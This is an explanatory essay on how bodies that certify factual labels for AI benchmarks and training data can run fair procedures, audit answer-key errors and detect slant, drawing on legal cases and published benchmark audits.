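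The Secretary then testified that he had read parts of the record, which held about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics. He had read the firms' written arguments at home and discussed the case with the Bureau of Animal Industry, the office that had presented the government's side. The bureau drafted 180 findings, which he signed after changing a few of the rates. The firms first saw the findings when they received the final order.

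In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court cancelled the order because the Secretary had adopted one side's findings after private talks, while the other side had no chance to learn what the government was claiming and answer it. The Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, and it declined to probe his thinking.

A certifier may likewise let staff or a language model sort a long file, but should personally read the sources that could settle the dispute. If the certifier has no time to do so, whoever did the reading should give the verdict. The Kansas City firms also asked for a tentative report they could criticise, and the department refused. A certifier should send both sides a one-page draft verdict and allow a week for comments, which takes little effort and will catch simple misreadings.

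Someone other than the original certifier should decide a challenge to a label. In Huang's experiment, students reviewed challenges to their own labels. When the student was wrong and the fact-checker was right, the student kept the wrong label a fifth of the time. The experiment did not test whether a second student would have done better, but a new reviewer would have no earlier label to defend.

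### Reasons, appeals and reopening

Outsiders can judge whether a certifier weighed the evidence only from its written reasons. These should explain how the certifier read the claim, which evidence decided it, why the losing side's best argument failed, and what new evidence would change the label. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to give such an account in at least some cases and to publish as much of the exchange as possible.

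Recording the reasons for a label also makes later disputes easier to settle. Huang and colleagues examined 29 labels that differed from their fact-checker's verdicts in SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. SciFact stores the evidence for each label, and in 12 cases they could see that this evidence did not support the label. They could not conclusively resolve many of the disagreements in two other data sets, which stored no such evidence.

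Either side may then appeal to the outside panel, which should read the whole file and decide afresh. The Social Security Administration decides cases afresh at several levels of internal review, but judges defer to the agency's findings of fact if a case reaches court. One appeal is enough for a disputed label, and deciding it afresh is practical because most files are short.

Reopening applies to labels that were reasonable when the certifier gave them but that later evidence has undermined, and it should have no deadline. Evans and colleagues would have evaluators keep re-examining provisional verdicts even if no AI system repeats the claim. Otherwise, a mistaken verdict could permanently deter systems from saying something true, so no new dispute would arise to correct it. They would also reverse any penalty for a claim that turns out to be true, as far as feasible.

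SciFact labels as true the claim that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. A 2011 study supported this. A 2024 study with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, a broader category that includes high blood pressure. The newer study doesn't directly contradict the claim, but a careful certifier would reopen the label and no longer leave it as a plain "true".

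### How much procedure a label deserves

Few labels justify all of these steps. The usual American test of how much procedure a decision needs comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and a strained back. In 1972 a state agency told him by letter that it thought he had recovered, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency stopped the payments. He could have had a hearing later, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped, as the Court had already required for welfare.

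He lost by six votes to two. The majority weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would take.

Eldridge would receive back pay if he won, and disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. The decision to end benefits rested mostly on medical reports, which doctors can present well in writing. Hearings for everyone would be expensive, and the money might come out of other claimants' benefits. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the majority was guessing about hardship. He noted that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

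The three factors suggest a rule of thumb that an extra review of a label is worth doing when it would prevent more expected harm than it costs. This is an interpretation of *Mathews*, since the Court gave no formula and said that cost alone does not settle the matter. If the review costs *C* and cuts the chance of error from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and an error would do harm worth *L*, the review is worth doing when (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* is greater than *C*. For example, a second review that costs $40 and cuts the chance of error from 5 per cent to 2 per cent is worth doing when an error would do more than $40 ÷ 0.03, or about $1,333, in harm.

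A single wrong answer may do little harm, but a model can repeat it many times. If a model gives the answer 100,000 times a year and each instance does two cents' worth of harm on average, the harm totals $2,000, and the review is worthwhile. The threshold also depends on the kind of claim. For a figure copied from a named table, a second look might cut the chance of error only from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so an error would have to cost more than $8,000 to justify the review. For a judgement about a medical dispute, a second look might cut the chance from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, which lowers the threshold to $400.

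A body should not estimate these percentages from how often its decisions are reversed on appeal. The parties in *Mathews* quoted reversal rates ranging from 3.3 per cent of all decisions to 58.6 per cent of one group of appealed decisions. Claimants could also submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time.

Extra review is worth more before a label enters a training set than before it enters a test. If a test label is wrong, the body can recalculate the benchmark score, much as the agency could have given Eldridge back pay. Recalculation cannot correct a model that has learnt from a wrong label, or undo what people have done because of the model's answers.

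Evans and colleagues would also match the effort to the case. At the lowest tier, anyone could run cheap, publicly available software on a doubtful statement. The most expensive tier is an exhaustive investigation, perhaps with a panel of specialists or a jury of randomly chosen people who have time to learn the subject. Evans and colleagues suggest that the AI system's owner could pay for the full investigation.

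### When only developers have lawyers

Letting parties pay for a fuller investigation favours whoever has the most money, and developers may be the only parties with lawyers. They could also win by challenging a label repeatedly. If each challenge to a correct label has a 10 per cent chance of overturning it, the chance that at least one of five independent challenges succeeds is 41 per cent. Once a certifier has decided a challenge and any appeal is over, the body should refuse further challenges to that label unless they bring evidence that the earlier decision-makers did not have.

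A developer could also file more challenges than the certifiers can handle. The body can give each developer a yearly allowance of free challenges, charge the full cost of any beyond it, and refund the charge if the challenge succeeds. Members of the public should not pay. A limit on the length of submissions would reduce the advantage of a large legal team.

Someone still has to make the case for the existing label. In Social Security hearings, the agency sends no lawyer to oppose the claimant, and the judge looks into both sides. A certifier can do the same in a simple dispute. In a complicated one, the body should use the developers' pooled fund to pay a specialist to defend the label.

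Even with these limits, a developer can inflate its score through justified challenges if it disputes only the errors that hurt it. Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels are wrong. Alder's model loses a mark on each of 20 and gains an unearned mark on each of the other 20, so its total score is correct. If Alder successfully challenges only the first 20, the answer key will have half as many errors, but Alder's score will be two percentage points too high.

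Birch has a reason to challenge labels that help Alder but not Birch. The body should therefore give every developer the same period to file challenges, then release all corrections at the same time. Its paid critics can concentrate on the labels that all the leading models match, because no developer will dispute those.

### Publishing reasons while keeping answers secret

A benchmark stops measuring what models know once they have trained on its answers. Publishing the reasons for each label would reveal those answers, and a developer that received the file on every question its model failed could soon reconstruct much of the answer key. But a developer that cannot see why its model's answer was marked wrong is in the same position as the Kansas City firms.

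The body should publish everything about disputed training labels, since they don't need to stay secret. For live test questions, a rule described in *Mathews* offers a partial answer. Disability claimants could not read the medical reports in their own files, but any representative they chose could, even a friend, so the U.S. Supreme Court considered the restriction insignificant. A developer could similarly name a representative who does no work on its models. That person would read the file on the body's premises, argue the case and sign an agreement not to reveal the question or the answer. The agreement would be hard to police, so the body should also limit how many files one representative may open.

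As soon as it decides, the body can publish the type of claim, the labelling rule involved and the result. It can hold back the full reasons until it retires the question. Huang and colleagues similarly revealed their hidden checks to the students once the main work was over, and the students agreed with 99.3 per cent of the answers.

Retiring each question as soon as someone disputes it would allow earlier publication, but developers could remove hard questions by challenging them. Retiring questions on a fixed date, such as a year after the test's release, avoids this. The Yang–Mills committee concluded that a group applying a delay should not also set its length, so the outside institutions that appoint the certifiers should choose the date.

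The public cannot challenge a secret label until that date, so paid critics have to do it instead. This is another reason to review test labels before anyone uses them.

### A guideline changes

Tolverin is a fictional drug. On 1 February a certifier labels two claims about it "true": that the national heart society recommends it for healthy people over 70, and that it lowers their risk of stroke. The file cites the society's guideline and two small trials. Alder buys the training set that contains both labels and trains a model on it.

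On 10 June the society withdraws its recommendation because a trial with 20,000 participants found no clear reduction in strokes. Two days later a pharmacist challenges both labels, attaches the new guideline and the trial, and proposes labelling both "false". The body posts the challenge, notifies everyone who bought the set and asks for replies by 3 July. Users of Alder's model have been getting the answer that tolverin works, so Alder defends the stroke label by citing the two earlier trials, which both found fewer strokes.

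The new guideline easily settles the claim about the recommendation. For the stroke claim, a second certifier reads all three trials and circulates a draft verdict of "false", reasoning that the large trial outweighs the small ones. Nobody finds a factual error in the draft, and the verdict becomes final on 17 July.

Alder appeals with a better argument. The large trial's margin of error runs from 12 per cent fewer strokes to 9 per cent more, so the trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. On 14 August the panel agrees and changes the label to "unsettled". It explains in its reasons that a further trial could settle the question by narrowing that range.

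| Claim | Label from 1 February | Label after the appeal | Earlier test scores that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The society recommends tolverin | True | False from 10 June | Stand |
| Tolverin lowers the risk of stroke | True | Unsettled | Recalculated |

The society's advice changed on 10 June, so the first label was correct until then and only needs an end date. The drug itself did not change, so the second label was overconfident from the start, although nobody could have known it in February. The body searches its files for other labels that cite the old guideline, finds nine, and reopens them all. Two of the nine are in a benchmark. If the body changes either, it can follow Huang and colleagues, who number each version of their benchmark, publish a change log, and compare models by rescoring stored answers against a single version.

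Under Evans and colleagues' approach, Alder would face no penalty for its model's statements before June, because a statement is not negligent if it was reasonable given the information available at the time. A model that lost marks in March for casting doubt on the drug should have them restored.

Correcting the file does not change the model that Alder has already trained, so the contract for the training set should require Alder to test the model within a month of receiving notice of a changed label. Alder should ask whether tolverin prevents strokes, and should also ask questions that presuppose it does, such as how much a healthy man of 75 should take to avoid a stroke. The model may have learnt to answer the first question cautiously while still giving other answers that treat the drug as effective.

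If the model still recommends the drug, Alder can quickly arrange to give it the new guideline whenever a user mentions tolverin. This will miss conversations where the user doesn't name the drug, so Alder should also add corrected examples to its next round of training and repeat the test afterwards. Retraining for this label alone would rarely pass the cost rule, but one round can correct hundreds of labels. If a wrong label could cause serious injury in the meantime, Alder should stop the model from advising on the subject until it passes the test. Alder should publish both test results and tell users what changed, since someone who asked about tolverin in March may still be taking it.

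## Measuring a certifier's errors and slant

Challenges reach only the labels that somebody has a reason to dispute, so a certifying body also has to look for errors itself.

### What audits of answer keys have found

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used sets of labelled images, text and sound for label errors. Software flagged labels that a trained model rated as unlikely. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. Error rates ranged from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for quick sketches. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels the software did not flag. Not every "error" had a clear correction.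 In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the workers agreed on a single better label for 1,428 of the 2,916 errors.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions made by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has drawn more criticism. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) says the makers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading models had failed. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used AI analysis and human reviewers to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29 per cent of these answers were incorrect or misleading, and that the exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each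 question. Scale AI later ran its own check and reported 18 per cent.

Accepting only questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a capable model's answer will usually differ from a wrong key. Suppose 3 per cent of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models fail all of these and 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 submissions, the filter keeps 30 questions with wrong keys and 97 with correct ones, so the error rate rises from 3 per cent to 24 per cent.

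SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 test of short factual answers, had 4,326 questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, removed near-duplicates and rebalanced the topics, which left 1,218. They checked those answers against the cited web pages and what search-equipped models found, and dropped 145 questions (12 per cent) that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. The error rate could be higher or lower than 12 per cent, because they corrected some answers without dropping the question, and some dropped questions may have had the right answer. Haas and colleagues work for Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both the original and the revised test. Although the revision did not change the leader, a certifying body should not leave one competitor to correct a shared answer key alone.

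Audits in 2026 looked mostly at questions that strong models had failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 programming problems that o3 did not consistently solve. Many of the automatic tests rejected working programs, in one case because the test required a function name that the problem never mentioned. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem before the set's release in 2024. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after software flagged 286 of the set's 731 tasks and five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

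In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 were in the question or the reference answer, 95 in the grading and 19 in the model's physics. One grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key listed the same quantity as √6*P*/18.

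The largest review of HLE came from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used outside experts and repeated attempts by several models, and their own staff made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions repaired only the worked explanation, so these figures don't give a rate of wrong answers either.

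| Answer key | Items that people reviewed | Faulty among those | Faulty in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sets of images, text and sound (average) | Flagged by software | 51% | At least 3.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that a model often failed | 59% | At least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 flagged by software | 87% | At least 34% |
| HLE, text-only physics | 98 that a model failed every time | 88% | At least 43% |
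| CMT-Benchmark (theory of materials) | All 50 | 60% | 60% |

The figures in the third column are high partly because reviewers looked where they expected to find faults. Reviewing only the questions a model failed also misses every wrong key that the model matched. Correcting only the wrong keys found this way inflates the model's score, just as selective challenges would inflate Alder's. On CMT-Benchmark, Ansari and colleagues reviewed every question, including those the model had passed, so the 60 per cent is a true rate, though it includes questions that were only ambiguous. A body that wants to know its error rate should review a random sample. It can also search suspicious labels, but should count the errors it finds there separately.

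### What label errors do to a score

Let *a* be the share of true-or-false claims that a model gets right, and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

The first term covers claims where the model and the label are both right. The second covers claims where both are wrong, so the model's mistake matches the label and is scored as correct. When answers are names or numbers, two mistakes seldom match, and the second term is close to zero. With *a* = 0.98 and *e* = 0.03, measured accuracy is 0.9506 + 0.0006, or about 0.951. The model therefore appears to err on almost 5 per cent of claims when its true error rate is 2 per cent.

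| True accuracy | Measured accuracy, with 3% of labels wrong | Share of marked "mistakes" that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.688 | 7% |
| 0.90 | 0.876 | 22% |
| 0.98 | 0.951 | 60% |
| 1.00 | 0.970 | 100% |

Wrong labels therefore matter more as models improve. A weak model's apparent failures are mostly its own mistakes, but as a model approaches perfect accuracy, they increasingly come from the answer key, until most of them do. Wrong labels also make strong models harder to compare. Two models with true accuracies of 0.98 and 0.99 differ by only ten correct answers in 1,000 questions, while thirty of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

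The formula fails when a model shares the key's mistakes. Suppose the model's 20 errors in 1,000 all match wrong labels among the key's 30. It then scores 990, while a perfect model scores 970. Something like this may already happen. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers during training) agreed with 78 per cent of the wrong labels the audit detected, while its peers agreed with 38 per cent. Probably it had seen the labels or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

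*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of tests that ask which meaning of a word a sentence uses, warns that a few memorised labels can decide which model ranks higher when scores are one point apart. It also describes a check for memorisation, in which auditors correct the wrong labels and rescore the model on those items. A model that had memorised the old labels would keep giving the old answers, so its score on those items would fall.

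Evidence is mixed on whether correcting benchmark errors changes model rankings. Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels in two image sets and found that the models stayed in the same order, although larger models had reproduced more of the wrong labels. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing faulty items shifted leaderboards noticeably.

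### Random error and slant

Suppose 30 of the 1,000 labels in a benchmark are wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, a topic with 100 claims will contain about three of them. If all 30 are among the 100 claims about one company, 30 per cent of the labels on that topic are wrong, although the overall error rate is still 3 per cent. A model can learn a consistent slant like this one, but not randomly scattered errors.

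An audit should therefore report error rates by topic and sample enough claims from each topic to detect errors. A random sample of ten of the 100 claims about this company would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of the thirty wrong labels.

To detect slant, auditors need to compare error rates, because the number of errors in each direction can mislead. Suppose they find twelve wrong labels about Alder, and ten of them favour it. If errors were equally likely to go either way, ten or more would favour Alder only about 2 per cent of the time. But if the correct label is unfavourable to Alder on 80 of its 100 claims, random mistakes will mostly favour it, because there are more unfavourable labels to get wrong. The certifier wrongly cleared Alder on 10 of those 80 claims (12.5 per cent) and wrongly faulted it on 2 of the other 20 (10 per cent). These rates are close,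 so there is little evidence of slant. Auditors should also count unjustified "unsettled" labels, since they can soften an unwelcome finding.

A set of labels can be slanted even when every label is correct. SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and Haas and colleagues suspect that highly similar questions like these often came from the same labeller. That cluster was harmless, but a body that labelled fifty of Alder's failures and five of Birch's would pass any check of its verdicts if they were all correct, so auditors should also examine how the body chose its claims.

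### Five checks

| Check | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Blind duplicate labelling | Slips, and rules that people read differently | Mistakes that both labellers make |
| Planted items with known answers | Careless or poorly informed certifiers | Errors on claims whose answer nobody knows |
| Hiding developers' names from some certifiers | Favouritism towards a developer | Bias about the subject of the claim |
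| Comparing panel members | A member who is unusually strict or lenient | Which member is right, or a lean they all share |
| Outside re-labelling of a random sample | A lean that runs through the whole body | Errors that the outsiders share |

When two people label the same item as a check for errors, the second must not see the first's verdict. For *ATBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents behave safely, two reviewers examined each item and a third settled disagreements. They changed only 5 verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", but 165 of the finer labels for the source and type of harm. Duplicate labelling is probably most useful where certifiers choose between many categories. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers judged each task before reading the software's analysis, but they saw only tasks the software had flagged. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how readily they found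 fault with sound ones.

**Planted items** should look like ordinary work and contain the usual mix of true and false claims, unlike the hidden checks in Huang's experiment, most of which had errors. If a certifier gets 2 of 50 planted items wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per cent. A test of that size can catch somebody who is guessing but can't rank two good certifiers. To test for slant, the body can plant matched pairs, with the same claim and evidence attached to Alder's name in one file and Birch's in the other, and give the two files to different certifiers. It must remove them before anyone trains on the labels.

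Hiding developers' names from graders prevents favouritism. To measure how much there would otherwise be, the certifier can show the names to a random half of its graders. Suppose graders who know that the answers came from the developer Alder mark 84 per cent of them correct, and those who don't know mark 80 per cent correct. With 1,000 answers in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2 per cent of the time. With 100 in each, chance could easily produce it. Because some graders see the names, the certifier should run the experiment on answers that won't count towards a published score.

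The certifying body should have outsiders re-label a sample of its items, chosen at random and without warning, as in the back-checks of Gujarat's auditors. The outsiders should record their verdicts before seeing the originals, and a third party should settle disagreements. The result still depends on who does the checking. FutureHouse found an error rate of 29 per cent where Scale AI found 18 per cent for the same subjects. On SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged 34.1 per cent of the tasks broken, while a review led by AI agents found 27.4 per cent. The body should publish the disputed labels along with the error rate so that readers can judge the outsiders' work too.

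AI reviewers make this cheaper but can miss many errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two AI judges found about two-thirds of the wrong labels that a person working blind had found in part of one image set, and almost none of those in another. AI reviewers are better suited to flagging doubtful labels for people to check. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four models to do this on fact-checking data. The researchers then corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous claims to a separate set. A certifying body should also separate the two, because an ambiguous claim needs rewriting rather than a new verdict.

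### Comparing judges in "Refugee Roulette"

Comparing panel members is useful when nobody knows the right answer to each case. *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag's 2007 study of American asylum decisions, is the best-known example. Asylum applicants must convince an official that they would face persecution at home.

Raw comparisons between judges can mislead when their cases differ. Between January 2000 and August 2004, immigration judges granted asylum to 54 per cent of applicants in San Francisco and 12 per cent in Atlanta, according to Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando*, but part of that gap may reflect the applicants' nationalities. Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues therefore also compared judges within one court, where a clerk assigns cases more or less at random, and looked at applicants from a single country. Each judge should then receive a similar mix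 of strong and weak cases, so large differences must come mainly from the judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent.

The study then looked for characteristics of judges that were associated with the differences. Female judges granted asylum in 54 per cent of cases and male judges in 37 per cent, according to a chart of the study's data in Pickens (2019), *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*. Judges who had worked for non-governmental organisations granted asylum more often than average, and those who had worked for the government granted it less often. The gap between women and men persisted within each career group, so differences in career background don't fully explain it.

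A certifying body that already draws its panels at random can use the same method. Suppose each certifier gives a first verdict on 100 randomly drawn claims, and the average certifier marks 20 of them "unsettled". Chance alone gives a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4, so a count between 12 and 28 is unremarkable. A certifier who marks 38 is 4.5 standard deviations above the average. If only specialists may judge certain claims, the body can compare those specialists only with others who draw from the same pool of claims.

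The comparison cannot settle whether the unusual certifier is wrong, because she may be the only one who reads the evidence closely. Before doing anything else, the certifying body should have others re-label some of her claims blind and examine the reasons on both sides. Forcing everyone towards the average would make the figures agree without making any label more accurate. *Refugee Roulette* does not recommend quotas for judges, and favours better training and more independent appeals. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a response by the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, who cautioned against drastic remedies and thought some inconsistency might have to be tolerated. A certifying body does not have to tolerate as much, because a second opinion on a label is much cheaper than a second asylum hearing.

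### Why agreement does not prove labellers right

High agreement between a body's certifiers does not prove that they are accurate. Suppose two certifiers label the same 1,000 true-or-false claims. On 950 of them, each certifier errs independently 3 per cent of the time. On the other 50, both rely on the same outdated textbook and reach the same wrong verdict, so these errors count as agreement.

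The two certifiers will disagree on about 55 claims. If all their errors were independent, the body could estimate that each made about half that many errors, or 28. But this estimate leaves out the 50 errors they share, which produce no disagreement, so each has actually made about 78.

Real labellers have agreed on errors in this way. Northcutt and colleagues found rare cases in which all five workers supported a correction that was wrong. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified, but at least 82 of the 500 problems in the set were still flawed. A shared interest can have the same effect as a shared textbook, as with the forensic experts who leaned towards whichever side had hired them.

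Agreement between two benchmarks may be even weaker evidence that their labels are correct. Land points out that people copy published labels, including errors, into later benchmarks, so two answer keys may match because both contain the same person's verdict. Auditors should trace each label to the evidence behind it before counting a match as confirmation.

The body can make shared errors less likely by choosing second labellers who trained elsewhere and asking them to find their own sources before opening the file. It can eventually check forecasts against outcomes instead of labellers' opinions. If a certifier gives 200 events a 0.7 chance each and only 100 happen, those estimates were too high on average.

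## Comparing the candidates

A low error rate in an independent recheck would be the best reason to choose a certifier, but few of the organisations that decide labels have published one, so the choice also depends on how they work. Does the certifier gain financially from one verdict over another? Do different people gather the evidence, judge it and train models on the result? Can someone who dislikes a verdict dismiss the certifier or cut off its income? Can outsiders read the reasons for a label and challenge it? Has anyone independently checked the labels?

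### Developers

AI developers make several of the best-known tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI wrote SimpleQA, and Google revised it. In December 2024 Google also released FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answer stays within a document supplied with the question.

There is a good case for letting developers certify labels. A team that trains a model can correct a label one day and use it the next, while the imaginary dispute over tolverin took two months. Only the developer can search its users' conversations for questions where its model misleads people. Developers can also pay for expertise. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, OpenAI recruited 262 doctors, who helped write more than 48,000 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. Customers abandon a model that gets drug doses wrong, so a developer gains from accurate labels on most everyday claims.

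That incentive is weaker when users are unlikely to notice an error, and it can reverse when a label concerns the developer's own safety record or decides a comparison with a rival. Forum AI, which sells evaluations, accepts in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that self-testing is the quickest way to catch new faults in a model, but objects that the same organisation also decides which failures matter and which results to disclose. The staff who settle the labels usually have no protection if a manager dislikes a verdict.

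Careful design can solve part of this problem. Google kept about half of the FACTS Grounding examples private and had models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic grade every answer, because each model tended to favour its own answers. But Google still chose the questions and held the private half. An outside body could not easily take over drafting labels for developers' training sets, but it could give the final verdicts in comparative tests.

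### Expert firms

Forum AI wants named experts to judge how models handle politics, health and breaking news. Campbell Brown, a former news anchor who ran Meta's news partnerships, founded it with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI safety at Meta. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), its network has more than 500 experts, including former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy and historian Niall Ferguson.

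Forum AI argues that the choice of judges matters more than the scoring method. An ordinary rater can tell whether an answer is coherent, but not whether it fairly describes both sides of a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. An automated benchmark can check a date but is much worse at checking whether an answer is candid about uncertainty. Well-known experts can make such judgements, and Forum AI expects them to resist pressure because they want to protect reputations they have spent decades building.

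Reputation probably deters crude favours. It is less useful against a bias the expert doesn't notice. Murrie's forensic experts also had professional reputations to protect, yet they favoured the side they thought had hired them. A public figure may also have an audience that expects a particular answer. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock scored the forecasts of 284 experts over about two decades and found that those most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less well-known colleagues. Forecasting is only one part of certifying, but outsiders can score it. Forum AI argues that its experts reason better about contested politics than current AI systems do, but it offers no test of this claim.

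The company's income raises more doubts than its choice of experts. Axios reports that it charges a monthly fee for evaluations and supplies AI companies with training data. A developer whose model does badly might therefore buy data from the company to improve the model. The company's first $3 million included money from the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI search company that competes with the chatbots Forum AI tests. AEF-1 would require an evaluator to disclose that tie. Some experts receive fees, others hold shares in Forum AI, and others hope that chatbots will cite them. Summers was a director of OpenAI when Axios published its article, though he left the board the following month. Anyone could discover that tie because Forum AI names its experts, which is an advantage over using anonymous labellers.

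Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports results from 3,136 prompts put to four chatbots in the first half of 2026. About 30 per cent of the answers contained at least one factual error.

| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% |
| Gemini | 25% |
| Claude | 41% |
| Grok | 43% |

The experts defined what a good answer looks like but did not grade all 12,542 answers. Forum AI adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the judges were too harsh or too lenient in the other 14 per cent. If they wrongly faulted 14 per cent of sound answers, even a perfect chatbot would appear to have a 14 per cent error rate. ChatGPT's rate is lower, at 9 per cent, so either the judges miss more errors than they wrongly flag, or they agree with the experts more often about facts than about neutrality.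 Repeated adjustment can also inflate the agreement rate, unless Forum AI measured it on answers it had not used for tuning.

The neutrality results depend even more on whose idea of the centre the judges learnt. Forum AI found that ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. A reader who distrusts the panel has little reason to accept these ratios. In a test that requires less trust, Forum AI gave each chatbot the statement that voter ID laws protect democracy and the statement that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received and Grok took the right-wing position both times, while Claude and Gemini discussed both without endorsing either. A certifier can check for inconsistency like ChatGPT's without first deciding who is right about voter ID.

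### Fact-checkers

Full Fact, a British charity that checks claims by politicians and the media, published the first report from its new chatbot benchmark in October 2026. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand, using benchmark answers that Full Fact had prepared, on five criteria:

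- factuality, which includes representing the evidence correctly;
- transparency about sources and uncertainty;
- timeliness;
- consistency over time and between wordings;
- civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. In their most serious mistakes, some gave outdated rules or figures as current, and several applied a rule from one of the United Kingdom's four nations to all of them. A label for such a claim needs to record when and where the claim is true.

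Asking the same question every day is a good way to find inconsistency, but it does not add to the answer key. Ten weeks of daily questions could produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, all scored against the same 22 benchmark answers. If one benchmark answer is wrong, about 70 of each chatbot's scores are wrong. Each question also makes up about 4.5 per cent of the total, so the test cannot reliably rank chatbots with similar scores.

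Full Fact has the most open procedure of the candidates so far. It promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full, and the appendix to the October report contains the questions, the benchmark answers and the analysis. Anyone can therefore dispute a label. However, developers can train on the published answers, so later rounds will need new questions. Separation of roles is weaker because one organisation sets the questions, prepares the answers and does the scoring.

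Full Fact's accounts show how much a fact-checker can depend on the companies it tests. Its *Funding* reports 2025 income of £3,054,478. Of this, about £767,000, or 25 per cent, came from listed grants and payments from Meta and Google, including a Google fund run through the Tides foundation. Full Fact says funders have no say in its editorial decisions.

Google gave Full Fact more than £1 million in 2024, directly or through funds it supports. Full Fact (2025) announced in October that Google had cut or not renewed all of this funding. It said it believed big American technology companies were trying to please the Trump administration, but gave no direct evidence of Google's motive. Tobitt (2026), in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m*, reports that the charity then cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce. A £400,000 grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation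 paid for the benchmark's first year, so no developer funded that work directly. But Full Fact's head of public affairs told Tobitt he hoped Google would return as a funder, so the charity still has a reason not to offend the company.

Other fact-checkers are in a similar position. PressOne.PH's *State of the Fact-Checkers* reports that 56.9 per cent of the organisations in an industry survey relied on a single funder for at least half their income. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied 34.3 per cent of income on average, down from 45.5 per cent.

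NPR, the American public radio network, divided the work differently. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), it worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, with a fact-check of each. The partners wrote two questions per story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard asked six chatbots the 30 questions, and NPR scored the answers against the fact-checks.

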